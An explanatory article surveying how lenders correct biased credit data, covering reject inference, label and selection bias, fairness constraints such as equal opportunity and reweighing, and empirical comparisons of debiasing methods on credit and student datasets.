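Bücker proves that when a lender approves people according to the best available prediction of default, any feature that helps to predict repayment also affects approval, because the lender will use every feature that improves the prediction. An exception is a feature that matters in a way the scorecard can't represent. For example, if both very short and very long employment were risky, a scorecard that could only add or subtract points for each extra year might miss the pattern.

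Without a shadow variable, the bank can only test how much its conclusions depend on an assumption. Bücker did this for existing customers, assuming that good applicants were at most 1.65 times as likely to be approved as bad ones with the same features. Of the nine effects that looked statistically significant among accepted borrowers, only the higher risk of people in the lowest credit bureau class still had a clear direction.

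### Retraining on guessed labels

Reject inference can also affect what happens when a lender repeatedly retrains its model. In a 2025 simulation by Scarone and Baeza-Yates that used no reject inference, accuracy slipped while recall rose. *The Illusion of Improvement* (Scarone and Baeza-Yates, 2026) tested several reject inference methods in a similar cycle, using two learning methods and three lending datasets. Accuracy improved, but recall collapsed, meaning the models got worse at screening out defaulters.

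This can happen when defaults are a minority. Suppose 200 of 1,000 applicants would default:

| | Early model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Defaulters rejected | 100 | 20 |
| Good applicants rejected | 120 | 10 |
| Accuracy | 78% | 81% |
| Share of defaulters caught | 50% | 10% |

The later model is more accurate because it rejects 110 fewer good applicants, but it also approves 80 more defaulters. Cut-off labelling could have this effect, because if it labels most rejected applicants as good, each round of training makes default look rarer than it is.

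### Approving some applicants the model rejects

Scarone and Baeza-Yates propose that lenders approve a small fraction of the applicants they would otherwise reject. In their experiments, approving 2% to 5% was enough to show how serious the problem was, at "near-zero cost". Accuracy was highest when the lender approved none of these applicants, but the models became better at identifying defaulters when it approved some.

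Random approval avoids the main weaknesses of the other methods. It produces real outcomes, and staff's hidden information can't affect who gets the loans. The lender also knows the exact chance of approval, so it can weight the outcomes correctly without having to estimate the weights. If it approves 5% of rejected applicants at random, each approved applicant represents 20 rejected applicants.

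The cost of test loans depends on how risky the rejected applicants are. With the loan size and losses that Kozodoi and colleagues assumed and an interest charge of about 17%, a lender breaks even if roughly 30% of these loans default. The 550 rejected applicants in the example have a default rate of 25%, so lending to them would earn about $9 per loan. If Monedo had accepted 30% of its applicants, about 78% of those it rejected would default. Each test loan would then lose about $107, and approving 50 of every 1,000 rejected applicants would cost around $5,300. A reliable test may be worth that much, though a single failed mortgage could cost far more.

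Such a test also harms some borrowers. If Monedo approved 50 people this way, about 11 would get a loan they could repay and 39 would default. The Swedish study of past defaults suggests that a visible default can make it harder to find work. The lender could limit the harm by offering smaller loans, but whether someone repays a small loan is weaker evidence about a large one. It could also approve only people just below the cut-off, which would be safer for the lender and borrowers, but the lender would learn nothing about applicants further down.

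### What is known about protected groups

There is little evidence on whether reject inference makes lending fairer. *Reject Inference* (2025), a conference abstract, says researchers have paid little attention to the question and warns that these methods might amplify bias if protected groups make up a large share of rejected applicants. It announces tests on LendingClub data and on another lender's records that include a real protected attribute, but gives no results. The comparisons by Kozodoi and colleagues and by Ehrhardt and colleagues measure performance across all applicants, which can hide opposite effects on different groups.

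The running example shows how much could depend on the method. Suppose the model knows only each applicant's group. After the lender fills in the missing labels, the training data show these repayment rates:

| Method | Favoured group | Disfavoured group |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 80% | 80% |
| Ignore rejected applicants | 85% | 90% |
| Label all rejected applicants bad | 51% | 27% |
| Cut-off labelling, 50% threshold | 91% | 97% |
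| Fuzzy augmentation | 85% | 90% |
| Parcelling, prudence factor of 2 | 79% | 83% |

Labelling every rejected applicant bad makes the disfavoured group look much riskier, because the lender rejected more of its members. Cut-off labelling has the opposite effect, since it assumes that every rejected applicant would have repaid. Parcelling comes closest here only because its factor of 2 happens to be close to the correct values of 1.8 for the favoured group and 2.4 for the disfavoured group. Using 2 for both still overestimates defaults in the favoured group and underestimates them in the disfavoured group.

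Random approvals could answer the question, but only with a much larger sample than a lender needs to detect a general problem. Approving 5% of the rejected applicants in the example would produce 10 loans in the favoured group and about 18 in the disfavoured group. To estimate a default rate of around 25% to within five percentage points, the lender would need nearly 300 loans in each group.

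## When can correcting biased data recover the truth?

A lender can't tell from its own records whether a correction has worked, because the records don't show which decisions were wrong or whether rejected applicants would have repaid. To test a correction, some researchers start with data they treat as correct, add a known bias, apply the correction and compare the result with the original. Others have proved which kinds of bias a correction can undo.

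### Accuracy on biased and unbiased labels

Researchers usually measure accuracy on test data with the same bias as the training data, and on that data, methods that make approval rates more equal often make models less accurate. They commonly describe this as a trade-off between fairness and accuracy. Suppose that, in the example with 1,000 applicants, one consistent standard would have approved 300 people in each group, but the lender approved all 300 in the favoured group and only 150 of the 300 in the other. A model that copies the lender's decisions is 100% accurate on the lender's records but 85% accurate by the consistent standard. A model that applies the consistent standard looks worse because it is only 85% accurate on the lender's records.

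Wick, Panda and Tristan, in *Unlocking Fairness*, tested this idea by simulation. Each artificial person had some features, a group, a true label and a recorded label. True labels and features were unrelated to group, and the researchers controlled how often bias changed the recorded label. They compared six models:

- a model trained on the biased labels
- a model trained on the true labels, as an ideal
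- a model that assigned labels at random
- a logistic regression with reweighing
- a model with a penalty for giving the two groups different average predictions on the training data
- a model with the same penalty, calculated on separate, unlabelled data without selection bias

Under label bias, the fairer models sometimes looked less accurate on the biased labels, but they were more accurate than the uncorrected model on the true labels, and their advantage grew as the bias increased. Wick and colleagues found the same pattern in the Compas reoffending data when they treated the recorded labels as true, removed cases until both groups had the same base rate, and then added label bias. When they kept the difference in base rates, the fairness methods made the model less accurate when the added bias was small and helped only when it was large.

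Selection bias was harder to correct. In this test, the disfavoured group made up a smaller share of people with favourable labels in the training data than in reality. The uncorrected model became unfair to the disfavoured group, while reweighing and the penalty on training data overcorrected, making the model unfair to the favoured group. All three lost accuracy as the bias grew. Only the penalty on separate data kept approval rates nearly equal.

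A reviewer of *Unlocking Fairness* for the machine learning conference NeurIPS (2019) objected that the method assumes the unlabelled data are fair and that such data may be hard to collect. This is less of a problem for a lender, which has the application forms of everyone it rejected. But the penalty pushes the groups' average predictions together, so it helps only if the groups' true rates are about equal.

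### What an equal opportunity constraint can recover

Blum and Stangl prove in *Recovering from Biased Data* that a model trained with a fairness constraint can sometimes learn the best possible rule even from badly biased data. They consider two biases, both affecting only the disfavoured group. Under-representation removes some cases from the data, at different rates for favourable and unfavourable labels. Mislabelling turns some favourable labels into unfavourable ones.

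Suppose there are 100 people in each group, of whom half look safe on paper and half look risky. In both groups, 80% of the safe-looking people and 20% of the risky-looking people merit approval. The best rule is to approve everyone who looks safe, which is wrong for 20% of people. Now suppose someone wrongly records half of the disfavoured group's favourable labels as unfavourable:

| | True favourable labels, each group | Recorded, favoured group | Recorded, disfavoured group |
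|---|---|---|---|
| 50 safe-looking people | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| 50 risky-looking people | 10 | 10 | 5 |

Only 20 of the 50 safe-looking people in the disfavoured group have favourable records, so a model that is given each person's group will reject that whole group.

An equal opportunity constraint prevents this by requiring the model to approve the same share of each group's recorded favourable cases. The best rule meets this requirement even on the biased records, because it approves 40 of 50 favourable cases in one group and 20 of 25 in the other, which is 80% in both. A model that rejects the whole disfavoured group approves 0% of that group's favourable cases, so it would have to reject the whole favoured group too.

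| Rule | Errors on the records | Errors on the true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the whole disfavoured group | 45 | 70 |
| Approve everyone who looks safe | 55 | 40 |
| Reject everyone | 75 | 100 |

The constraint rules out the first row, and the best rule has the fewest recorded errors of those that remain.

Blum and Stangl give the exact conditions for this to work. Let r be the disfavoured group's share of the population, η the share of people for whom the best rule is wrong, and ν the share of the disfavoured group's favourable labels that someone recorded wrongly. Let β₊ and β₋ be the shares of that group's truly favourable and unfavourable cases that stay in the data. The constraint recovers the best rule if

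(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν)β₊ − ηβ₋] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₋ − η(1 − 2ν)β₊] > 0

If the first condition fails, rejecting everyone produces fewer recorded errors than the best rule, and if the second fails, approving everyone does. In the example, the constraint works until 75% of the disfavoured group's favourable cases are mislabelled. A smaller disfavoured group makes recovery easier, because the correctly labelled group then has more influence on the shared rule. If the disfavoured group is at most a third of the population and the best rule is wrong for less than a quarter of people, the constraint works however much bias there is.

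These results assume unlimited data, equal true base rates and a best rule that is equally accurate for both groups. In *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, Sharma and Deshpande (2023) relax some of these assumptions. They prove that the conditions remain sufficient if the best rule is more reliable for some kinds of people than for others, within a limit. They also extend the result to any data distribution if the model can decline to decide a small share of cases, for a penalty.

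### Where reweighting and demographic parity fail

The equal opportunity constraint changes the training procedure, so it isn't pre-processing. Blum and Stangl also study a pre-processing method that gives extra weight to the disfavoured group's favourable labels until that group's base rate matches the favoured group's. Unlike standard reweighing, it leaves the favoured group's weights unchanged.

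In the example, each of those labels gets a weight of 3. The 20 favourable labels of safe-looking people then count as 60, against 30 unfavourable ones, so the model correctly approves these people. The 5 favourable labels of risky-looking people count as 15, against 45 unfavourable ones, so the model correctly rejects them. But the weighted share of favourable labels is 67% for safe-looking people and 25% for risky-looking people, while the true shares who merit approval are 80% and 20%. A correction can therefore produce the right decisions but the wrong probabilities, and a lender needs the right probabilities if it charges riskier borrowers more.

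Reweighting can fail when label bias and selection bias occur together. Suppose 60 of 240 people in the disfavoured group merit approval and the features identify them perfectly. The data omit two thirds of the other 180 and mislabel half of the 60 as unfavourable. That leaves 30 favourable labels among 120 people, or 25%. This matches both the group's true rate and the favoured group's rate, so reweighting changes nothing. But the people who merit approval have 30 favourable and 30 unfavourable labels, so the model has no basis for choosing either label for them. If 60% of them were mislabelled, the reweighted model would reject the whole group. Equal opportunity still works in this case.

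Demographic parity can fail when cases are missing, even if the features are perfect. Suppose 50 of 100 people in each group merit approval, but 25 of the 50 in the disfavoured group are missing from the data. The best rule approves 25 of the remaining 75 people in that group, or 33%, and half of the favoured group, so a model that has to approve equal shares of both groups can't follow it.

Blum and Stangl write that demographic parity has similar limitations under mislabelling, but this does not seem to follow from their model. Mislabelling removes nobody from the data, so the best rule still approves half of each group in the earlier example, and it has fewer recorded errors than any other rule that approves equal shares of each group. Sharma and Deshpande also derive conditions under which demographic parity recovers the best rule.

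Equalised odds, a stricter version of equal opportunity, has the opposite pattern. It also requires the model to approve the same share of each group's unfavourable cases. The best rule meets this requirement when favourable cases are missing at random within the disfavoured group, a result that *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (2022) uses as a case study. Under mislabelling, the wrongly recorded people count as unfavourable cases, so the best rule violates the requirement. In the example, it approves 10 of the favoured group's 50 unfavourable cases and 30 of the other group's 75.

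### How each bias changes the recorded probabilities

Favier and colleagues describe the two biases more generally. Let p be the true probability that a person with given features and group membership has the favourable label, and q the same probability in the biased data.

Label bias makes q a linear function of p:

q = (1 − u)p + v(1 − p)

Here u is the share of the group's favourable labels that the bias made unfavourable, and v is the share of its unfavourable labels that the bias made favourable.

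Selection bias multiplies the odds by a constant:

q / (1 − q) = δ × p / (1 − p)

In this formula, δ is the share of the group's favourable cases that stay in the data, divided by the share of its unfavourable cases that stay.

| True probability | Recorded, if half of the favourable labels are changed | Recorded, if half of the favourable cases are missing |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | 67% |
| 50% | 25% | 33% |
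| 20% | 10% | 11% |

This kind of label bias limits how certain the recorded outcomes can be. If it changes half of a group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones, no kind of applicant in that group can have a recorded approval rate above 50%. Favier and colleagues prove that if each group includes some people who are certain to be approved and others who are certain to be rejected, this bias cannot explain a gap in recorded approval rates between groups with equal true rates. Loan files probably come close to meeting this condition, since lenders approve nearly all very strong applicants and reject nearly all very weak ones.

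Both formulas normally keep people in the same order within their group, so correcting the probabilities has the same effect on decisions as choosing a different cut-off for each group. Analysts cannot always tell from the pattern of distortion which kind of bias caused it, because the label bias that Jiang and Nachum describe multiplies the odds by a constant when the fairness constraint is demographic parity, as selection bias does here.

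Reweighing also multiplies each group's odds by a constant. Favier and colleagues show that this exactly reverses selection bias if the groups' true base rates are equal and selection left the overall base rate unchanged. Suppose two groups each have 100 applicants, half of whom merit the favourable label. Selection removes 25 favourable cases from one group and 25 unfavourable cases from the other. The overall rate is still 50%, and reweighing restores even odds in both groups.

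The 450 borrowers in the lending example meet only the first condition, so reweighing equalizes the groups' repayment rates but leaves them too high.

### Why closing the gap can overshoot

Even a perfect model can show a demographic parity difference on data with selection bias. Suppose again that each group has 50 safe-looking people, 80% of whom merit approval, and 50 risky-looking people, 20% of whom do. If half of the disfavoured group's favourable cases are missing from the data, 30 of its safe-looking people and 45 of its risky-looking people remain. The best rule, which approves only safe-looking people, then approves 40% of the disfavoured group and 50% of the favoured group. In the full population, it would approve 50% of each group.

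A method that removes this 10-point difference will overcorrect. To reach 50% in the disfavoured group on the biased data, it would have to approve a sixth of the risky-looking people too. In the full population, it would then approve 58% of the disfavoured group and 50% of the favoured group. Favier and colleagues prove that if selection works against only one of the two groups, the correct model will have a gap on the biased data unless the features carry no information about the label. They use this to explain why the fairness penalty in Wick and colleagues' simulation worked on unbiased data but overcorrected on the training data.

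In theory, reweighing should avoid this problem because it balances the labels rather than the model's predictions. If a model can use each person's group, reweighing in this example gives safe-looking people in both groups a 75% chance of meriting approval, slightly below the true 80%. Yet reweighing also overcompensated in the simulation. In one passage, Favier and colleagues include reweighing among the methods that overshoot, but in another they say it dealt with selection bias as predicted. The simulation can't show which description is right, because it always included 20% label bias alongside the selection bias.

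### One dataset with many possible histories

Favier and colleagues also show that biased data can fit many different truths. One of their invented datasets contains 90 men and 90 women, with these recorded rates of the favourable label:

| | Bachelor's degree | Master's degree | Doctorate | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 33% | 67% | 67% | 56% |
| Women | 33% | 33% | 67% | 44% |

Suppose men and women truly have the same overall rate, and that label bias caused the difference. That rate could be anything from 33% to 67%. Three of the possibilities are:

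| True rate | What the bias did | Men's true rates, by degree | Women's true rates, by degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | Turned a sixth of men's favourable labels and a third of women's into unfavourable ones | 40%, 80%, 80% | 50%, 50%, 100% |
| 50% | Turned a ninth of men's unfavourable labels into favourable ones, and a ninth of women's favourable labels into unfavourable ones | 25%, 63%, 63% | 38%, 38%, 75% |
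| 33% | Turned a third of men's unfavourable labels and a sixth of women's into favourable ones | 0%, 50%, 50% | 20%, 20%, 60% |

All three would produce the same records, although a woman with a doctorate has a true chance of 100%, 75% or 60% depending on which is right. More records from the same process would not show which one is. Massaging would give both groups a rate of 50%, but nothing in the data supports that rate over the others.

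If selection bias caused the difference instead, the data would show only that selection favoured people with the favourable label about 1.6 times as strongly among men as among women. Any true rate above 0% and below 100% would be possible.

### How the methods performed in controlled tests

Favier and colleagues tested several methods on artificial data in which group and label were independent. They added increasing amounts of each type of bias to the training data, measured the results on the original data, and averaged them over ten runs.

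| Method | Under label bias | Under selection bias |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial debiasing, which trains a model so that a second model can't guess the group from its predictions | Best overall | Overcorrected and lost accuracy |
| Learned fair representations | Poor | Poor |
| Disparate impact remover | Less affected than the others | Less affected than the others |
| Reweighing | Failed, as predicted | Did worse than expected |

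The strong result for the disparate impact remover may not carry over to lending, where applicants' incomes, debts and credit scores are related. The method repairs one feature at a time, which suited the simulation because the simulated features were independent of each other within each combination of group and label.

The weak result for reweighing is more surprising, because in theory reweighing should be able to reverse this bias. Favier and colleagues have no firm explanation, but suspect that their random forest responded too weakly to the weights. Repeating the test with other kinds of model would help show whether the theory is wrong or the choice of model caused the weak result.

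In *No evaluation without fair representation*, Legast, Calders and Fouss (2026) ran a similar test on real datasets with little discrimination. They chose data with a numerical score behind each label, such as an exam grade. To create label bias, they subtracted a penalty from the disfavoured group's scores, added random noise and applied the usual pass mark. They created selection bias in three ways, one of which was to remove members of the disfavoured group at random.

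When Legast and colleagues tested the models on the original data, they found no trade-off between fairness and accuracy. How well each method worked depended on the dataset and on the type and strength of the bias. However, they had to assume that the original data were fair, and a lender has no such data to test on. They also cite an earlier experiment with both fair and biased labels, in which some methods that did well on the biased labels did worse on the fair ones.

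### Lenders reject people because of their features

Blum and Stangl's theory assumes that the chance of bias depends only on a person's group and true label, as does the theory of Favier and colleagues. A strong applicant and a borderline one from the same group who both merit a loan would then be equally likely to be wrongly refused, or to be missing from the data. In a 2024 follow-up, Favier and colleagues call this assumption "unrealistic". For example, they say a job applicant with a foreign-sounding name may face more rejections than a compatriot with a more common name. They suggest letting features affect the bias within a limit, but leave the proofs for later.

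For repayment labels, a lender's scorecard almost reverses the assumption. It selects people by their features and can't use the true outcome, which isn't known yet. If the lender follows the scorecard strictly, outcomes are missing at random, so the observed repayment rate for each kind of borrower is already correct, and reweighing introduces an error.

Recall the lender that approved everyone with a default risk of 20% or less. Its records correctly show that borrowers at the cut-off default 20% of the time, whichever group they belong to. Reweighing changes the odds by a different factor in each group. A model that knows each person's group would learn these risks:

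| True default risk | Learned for favoured group | Learned for disfavoured group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| 20% | 17.9% | 25.7% |

The model now treats equally risky people differently, and penalises the group that the lender probably meant to help.

The assumption is closer to the truth when staff act on facts they don't record. In the earlier court-judgment example, two people with the same recorded features had different chances of approval because one had an unpaid debt. But staff can act on such facts only for applicants they consider. If a scorecard automatically rejects everyone below a minimum credit score, those applicants have zero chance of appearing in the data whether or not they would repay, and no constant factor can describe that.

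For approval labels, the assumption conflicts with Kamiran and Calders' view that discrimination mostly decides borderline cases. The score penalty that Legast and colleagues used fits that view better, because a small penalty changes the result only for people near the pass mark.

### Unfairness that remains after an adjustment

Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, prove that when a lender imposes equal opportunity on a sample chosen by its past decisions, the adjusted model still disadvantages, under certain conditions, the group that those decisions treated worse. Equal opportunity succeeds in Blum and Stangl's proof because that proof assumes missing cases are unrelated to features, which is usually untrue of a lender's data.

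The lending example shows how this happens. Suppose the lender always approved the people with the highest scores in each group. It now builds a model that approves 80% of the recorded repayers in each group, which appears to satisfy equal opportunity:

| | Favoured group | Disfavoured group |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded repayers | 255 | 135 |
| Recorded repayers the model approves | 204 (80%) | 108 (80%) |
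| Everyone who would repay | 400 | 400 |
| Share of them the model approves | 51% | 27% |

Kallus and Zhou attribute such results to "disparate benefit of the doubt", meaning that the lender went further down the list of creditworthy applicants in one group than in the other. As a result, the disfavoured group's recorded repayers have unusually high scores for their group, and a cut-off that suits them is too strict for the rest of the group.

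They simulated 100,000 applicants in two equal-sized groups, using the number of bank accounts and past delinquencies as features. The disadvantaged group had fewer accounts and more delinquencies on average, and past approvals depended on the same features as repayment. If the adjusted model approved between 58% and 95% of the recorded repayers in each group, it approved a smaller share of the disadvantaged group's repayers when applied to all applicants.

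How a lender selected people affects which group is still disadvantaged after the correction, so the lender can't assume it will be the group it expected. Kallus and Zhou divided real credit card customers at the median age of about 32 and removed the 10% with the lowest incomes. Enforcing equal opportunity on the remaining data then disadvantaged younger people. When they instead removed the 10% with the lowest income per dependant, it disadvantaged older people.

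They found a similar problem in records of New York's stop-and-frisk policy, under which police stopped and searched people in the street. They trained a model to predict who was carrying a weapon, and adjusted it to target 11% of innocent people in every ethnic group in the police data. They estimated that in the city as a whole, it would target 11% of innocent people who were white, 14% to 15% of those who were Black and 20% of those who were white Hispanic. The estimate assumes that no recorded facts other than precinct and race were a source of bias.

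The adjustment leaves no unfairness in the special case where a person's chance of being in the data depends only on their group. Recorded repayers in each group then have the same mix of features as all repayers in that group. A lender that approved 60% of one group and 30% of the other at random would meet this condition.

Otherwise, Kallus and Zhou recommend importance weighting, with weights that also depend on each person's group. The lender can then estimate what share of all repayers in each group a model would approve, and choose cut-offs that make those shares equal. The usual limits of importance weighting still apply. In the table above, the lender approved nobody below a certain score, so no weights could account for the people below it who would have repaid.

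### Equal base rates or equal treatment?

A correction also depends on what the data would look like without bias. Favier and colleagues compare two assumptions about this. The first is that groups have equal base rates. The second is that people with the same features have the same chance of the favourable label whatever their group, even if the groups' features and overall rates differ. They call the second assumption "We're All Equal", a name that Wick and colleagues use for the first.

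Wick and colleagues defend the assumption of equal base rates by arguing that race, gender and religion have no bearing on people's capability or potential, and so should have no bearing on labels such as whether someone is qualified for a job. They accept that the assumption may be wrong for some data, and leave users to judge. Blum and Stangl also say it may be unrealistic in some settings, but they point to evidence that some groups with very different arrest rates commit certain offences at similar rates.

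That defence is weaker for loan repayment. Repayment depends on a person's reliability, but also on income, savings and family help, and past discrimination may have left one group with less of all three. Its members could then default more often on the same loans even if the data recorded every outcome correctly. A lender might still aim for equal approval rates, but that would be a policy choice rather than a way to recover true repayment rates.

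The assumption of equal treatment given the features allows for such differences. Bhutta and colleagues use a similar standard when they compare mortgage applicants with the same risk factors. But under this assumption the features are taken as they are, and identical credit files may be less reliable evidence about people in one group than in another. Favier and colleagues note that the assumption can justify leaving the protected attribute out of the model, but they also repeat the usual objections that other features may reveal the group and that a lender needs the attribute to check for unfairness. They don't endorse either assumption. Local massaging falls between the two, as it equalises rates only among people who share certain legitimate features.

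Under some assumptions, the data can at least rule out an explanation:

| Cause of the bias | If true base rates are equal | If people with the same features truly have equal chances |
|---|---|---|
| Label bias | The recorded rates must allow at least one shared true rate | The two groups' recorded probabilities must have a linear relationship |
| Selection bias | Any data could fit | The two groups' recorded odds must differ by a constant factor |

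The degree dataset fails both tests in the last column. Men and women have the same recorded rates at bachelor's and doctoral level but not at master's level, a pattern that neither a linear relationship nor a constant factor can produce. But the tests also rely on the assumption that bias doesn't depend on features. An employer biased only against women with master's degrees would produce the same data, even if men and women with the same degree truly had equal chances.

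A lender could test both assumptions about repayment directly by approving some applicants at random. The results would show whether the groups repay at the same overall rate, and whether applicants with the same features repay at the same rate in each group. The second test would need many more loans, because the lender would have to compare the groups separately for each combination of features.

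## How well do these methods perform on credit data?

When a lender's labels are biased, a good correction can appear to reduce accuracy in tests on the lender's own records, because the test data contain the same bias. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) points out that many fairness measures have the same weakness, because they compare predictions with "true" labels that may be biased. Researchers often acknowledge that labels may be biased but rarely measure the bias.

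### What the public credit datasets leave out

German Credit contains 1,000 loans from the 1970s, and 30% of the borrowers count as bad risks. About 190 borrowers are 25 or younger. Setting aside 40% of the data for testing puts only about 76 of them in the test set. Chance alone could then shift the measured gap in approval rates between younger and older borrowers by about 11 percentage points in either direction.

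US mortgage disclosure data are much larger and record applicants' race, ethnicity and sex, but they record only the lender's decision, not whether the borrower repaid. A test on them, such as DualFair's, therefore can't show whether a corrected model approves people who would repay. LendingClub's files record repayment, but only for loans the company made, and they don't include borrowers' race or sex.

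Researchers often reuse the same few datasets. Hirzel and Feffer (2023), in *A Suite of Fairness Datasets for Tabular Classification*, write that most papers on fairness methods use a handful at most, and they provide software that fetches 20. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) compares methods on six tasks drawn from only three datasets: census incomes, Compas and one credit dataset.

### Tests against truer labels

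In *Real-life performance of fairness interventions*, Lenders and Calders (2023) created a dataset of 856 secondary school students, rather than borrowers, with two labels for each student. The first label is whether the student passed an exam, which Lenders and Calders treat as fair between boys and girls.

The second label comes partly from people's guesses. Each participant saw eight student profiles, with facts such as study time and alcohol consumption and a name that indicated the student's sex, and ranked the students by expected performance. Some participants first saw material suggesting that boys do worse at school. Lenders and Calders labelled the two lowest-ranked students in each set as failing and the two highest-ranked as passing, and left the other four with their real results.

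| | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 428 | 428 |
| Really passed | 84% | 81% |
| Labelled as passing | 76% | 58% |
| Really passed, but labelled as failing (share of those who passed) | 15% | 30% |

The wrong labels depended on study time as well as sex. Among the 272 students who reported studying for less than two hours, 94 had passed but got a failing label. Theories that assume bias depends only on a person's group and true label would not account for this pattern.

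Lenders and Calders trained models on the biased labels and tested them on the real exam results. Massaging narrowed the gap between boys and girls, but the models were less accurate than those trained without correction. The same happened with a method that adjusts the weight of each error during training until the model meets a fairness target. Both methods had looked effective when tested on the biased labels. Lenders (2024), in *Targeted Approaches Against Discrimination*, calls the result "window dressing", because the groups' pass rates become more equal without the right students passing.

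The table suggests why massaging failed. Massaging moves both groups' labelled pass rates towards the midpoint of 67%, although more than 80% of each group really passed. To do so, it would relabel 38 girls as failing and 38 boys as passing. If it picked them at random from the girls labelled as passing and the boys labelled as failing, about 36 of the girls and 22 of the boys would really have passed, and the number of wrong labels would rise from 183 to about 211. Massaging picks borderline cases instead, which may work better.

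Situation testing compares each person with similar people in both groups to find labels that look discriminatory. It did better, particularly with logistic regression, but its results varied with the type of model.

Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024), in *ABCFair*, tested ten methods on the same students, including four that change the data. The methods that seemed to have the best trade-off between fairness and accuracy on the biased labels did worse on the exam results, which supports the warning about biased test labels. But they also found that greater fairness generally went with greater accuracy on the exam results, which was not true of massaging in the earlier test. They used different methods and only neural networks, so the two studies don't necessarily conflict.

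Another approach is to model how the labels became biased. In *ProbLog4Fairness*, Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues (2025) gave their model the probability that bias had changed a student's label, separately for boys and girls. Using these probabilities, the model learned the true labels that would best explain the recorded ones. It predicted the exam results better than massaging did, although massaging looked better when tested against the biased labels. A simpler version, which assumed that bias only turned passes into fails, did even better.

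A lender would struggle to copy this, because Adriaensen and colleagues assumed they knew how common each kind of wrong label was. They warn that if a model has to learn the bias and the true labels together, several combinations of the two can fit the data equally well. They suggest estimating the bias from a small sample that has both the biased and the true labels. For a lender, loans approved at random could provide part of such a sample.

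We can't tell from the student data which method is best for credit. The data have no selection bias because everyone took the exam, and the participants were volunteers recruited online, not loan officers.

### What greater equality costs in profit

Credit datasets don't have a second, more accurate label to check the recorded one against. Tests on them can show whether a method makes approval rates or error rates more equal, and how much accuracy it loses in predicting the recorded repayments, but not whether it has corrected the labels.

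In *Fairness in Credit Scoring*, Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann (2021) compared eight methods on seven datasets of between 1,000 and 307,511 people. The label was repayment, and the protected group was people under 25, who made up between 2% and 20% of each dataset. They tested each method that changes the data or the outputs with four types of model and five versions of the training data, which gave 140 results per method.

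The table shows the average change compared with a model with no correction. The last column is the profit lost divided by the reduction in the gap between the groups' approval rates.

| Method | What it does | Profit | Approval gap | Profit lost per 10% cut in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | Weights the data | −23.0% | −66.0% | 3.5% |
| Disparate impact remover | Repairs the features | −10.6% | −5.3% | 19.9% |
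| Prejudice remover | Penalises predictions that reveal the group | −4.3% | −11.5% | 3.7% |
| Adversarial debiasing | Trains against a second model that guesses the group | −13.9% | −9.4% | 14.8% |
| Meta fair algorithm | Trains under a fairness constraint | −7.3% | +7.5% | Gap grew |
| Reject option | Changes uncertain decisions to favour the disfavoured group | −30.7% | −74.8% | 4.1% |
| Equalised odds adjustment | Adjusts decisions to equalise error rates | −59.7% | −25.8% | 23.1% |
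| Platt scaling | Recalibrates scores within each group | −27.0% | +85.3% | Gap grew |

Kozodoi and colleagues recommend the prejudice remover for lenders that can replace their model, and the reject option for those that can't. But by the measure in the last column, reweighing reduced the gap at the lowest cost, even though it closed two thirds of the gap and the last part usually costs more to close than the first. The disparate impact remover reduced the gap little for its cost, although the average AUC rose slightly with it.

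The study's profit figures may overstate the cost of methods that refuse more applicants who would have repaid. A borrower who repays earns the lender 26.6% of the loan, and a defaulter costs it 27.5% on average. But as published, the formula also subtracts the interest the lender could have earned from good applicants it refused. Suppose 80 of 100 applicants would repay a €100 loan, and the lender approves 60 of those 80 and 10 of the other 20. It earns about €1,320, but the formula gives about €790. If a correction method makes the lender refuse five more good applicants, its real profit falls by 10%, while the formula shows a fall of 34%.

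The paper's most optimistic conclusion is that lenders can reduce discrimination "to a reasonable extent" for about 4.9% of profit. It measures discrimination as the average of the differences between the groups' error rates, and giving up 4.9% of profit brings this average below 0.2. A lender could still be approving 80% of older applicants who would repay but little more than 60% of younger ones, with a similar gap among applicants who would default. Removing the difference completely cost more than 35% of profit. Both figures come from the models that performed best on the test data, but a lender has to choose its model before seeing those results.

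Some of the lost profit may reflect real differences in risk. If younger borrowers default more often, a lender using a method that ignores this difference will approve more applicants who default or reject more older applicants who would have repaid.

### The Southern European lender

A newer study, *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (2026), seems to show a much smaller loss. It used 20,000 loan applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe, with a twelve-month default rate of 15.2%. The records did not include ethnicity, so the study used applicants' surnames and postcodes to identify a group that is probably disadvantaged. It set aside a fifth of the data for testing.

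| Model | Correction | AUC | Disparate impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | None | 0.734 | 0.67 |
| Logistic regression | Reweighing | 0.723 | 0.85 |
| Gradient boosting | Adversarial debiasing | 0.765 | 0.84 |
| Neural network | None | 0.792 | 0.58 |

A fourth approach, the reject option, gave a ratio of 0.81 with a neural network. Because the study reports each correction with a different type of model, it can't show which correction works best. Reweighing does have a direct comparison, in which the ratio rose from below the 80% threshold to above it and the AUC fell by only 1.1 points.

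But the study's figures are inconsistent. For the uncorrected logistic regression, it reports a ratio of 0.67 and a gap of 5.7 percentage points between the two groups' approval rates. These imply that the model approved about 12% of the disadvantaged group and 17% of everyone else. Since about 85% of borrowers repaid, a model that approved so few people could be correct for at most about a third of borrowers, yet the reported accuracy is 78.5%. The rates would make more sense as the shares of people predicted to default, but then the disadvantaged group would have received fewer unfavourable predictions than everyone else, not more.

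The study also describes the model's probabilities as well calibrated, with an average squared error of 0.162. A model that gave everyone a 15.2% risk of default would have an error of only 0.129. These problems make the study weak evidence that reweighing does little harm to predictive performance.

It is also unclear how the file can contain repayment outcomes for applications rather than loans. If the lender recorded outcomes only for people it approved, the results don't cover those it refused.

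### Correcting for age and sex together

Pérez-Peralta and colleagues tested their rules for merging age and sex on German Credit, and also tried applying one correction to the data and another during training. Reweighing the data and then training with adversarial debiasing reduced the difference in error rates between age groups to 0.00 under both the OR and AND rules.

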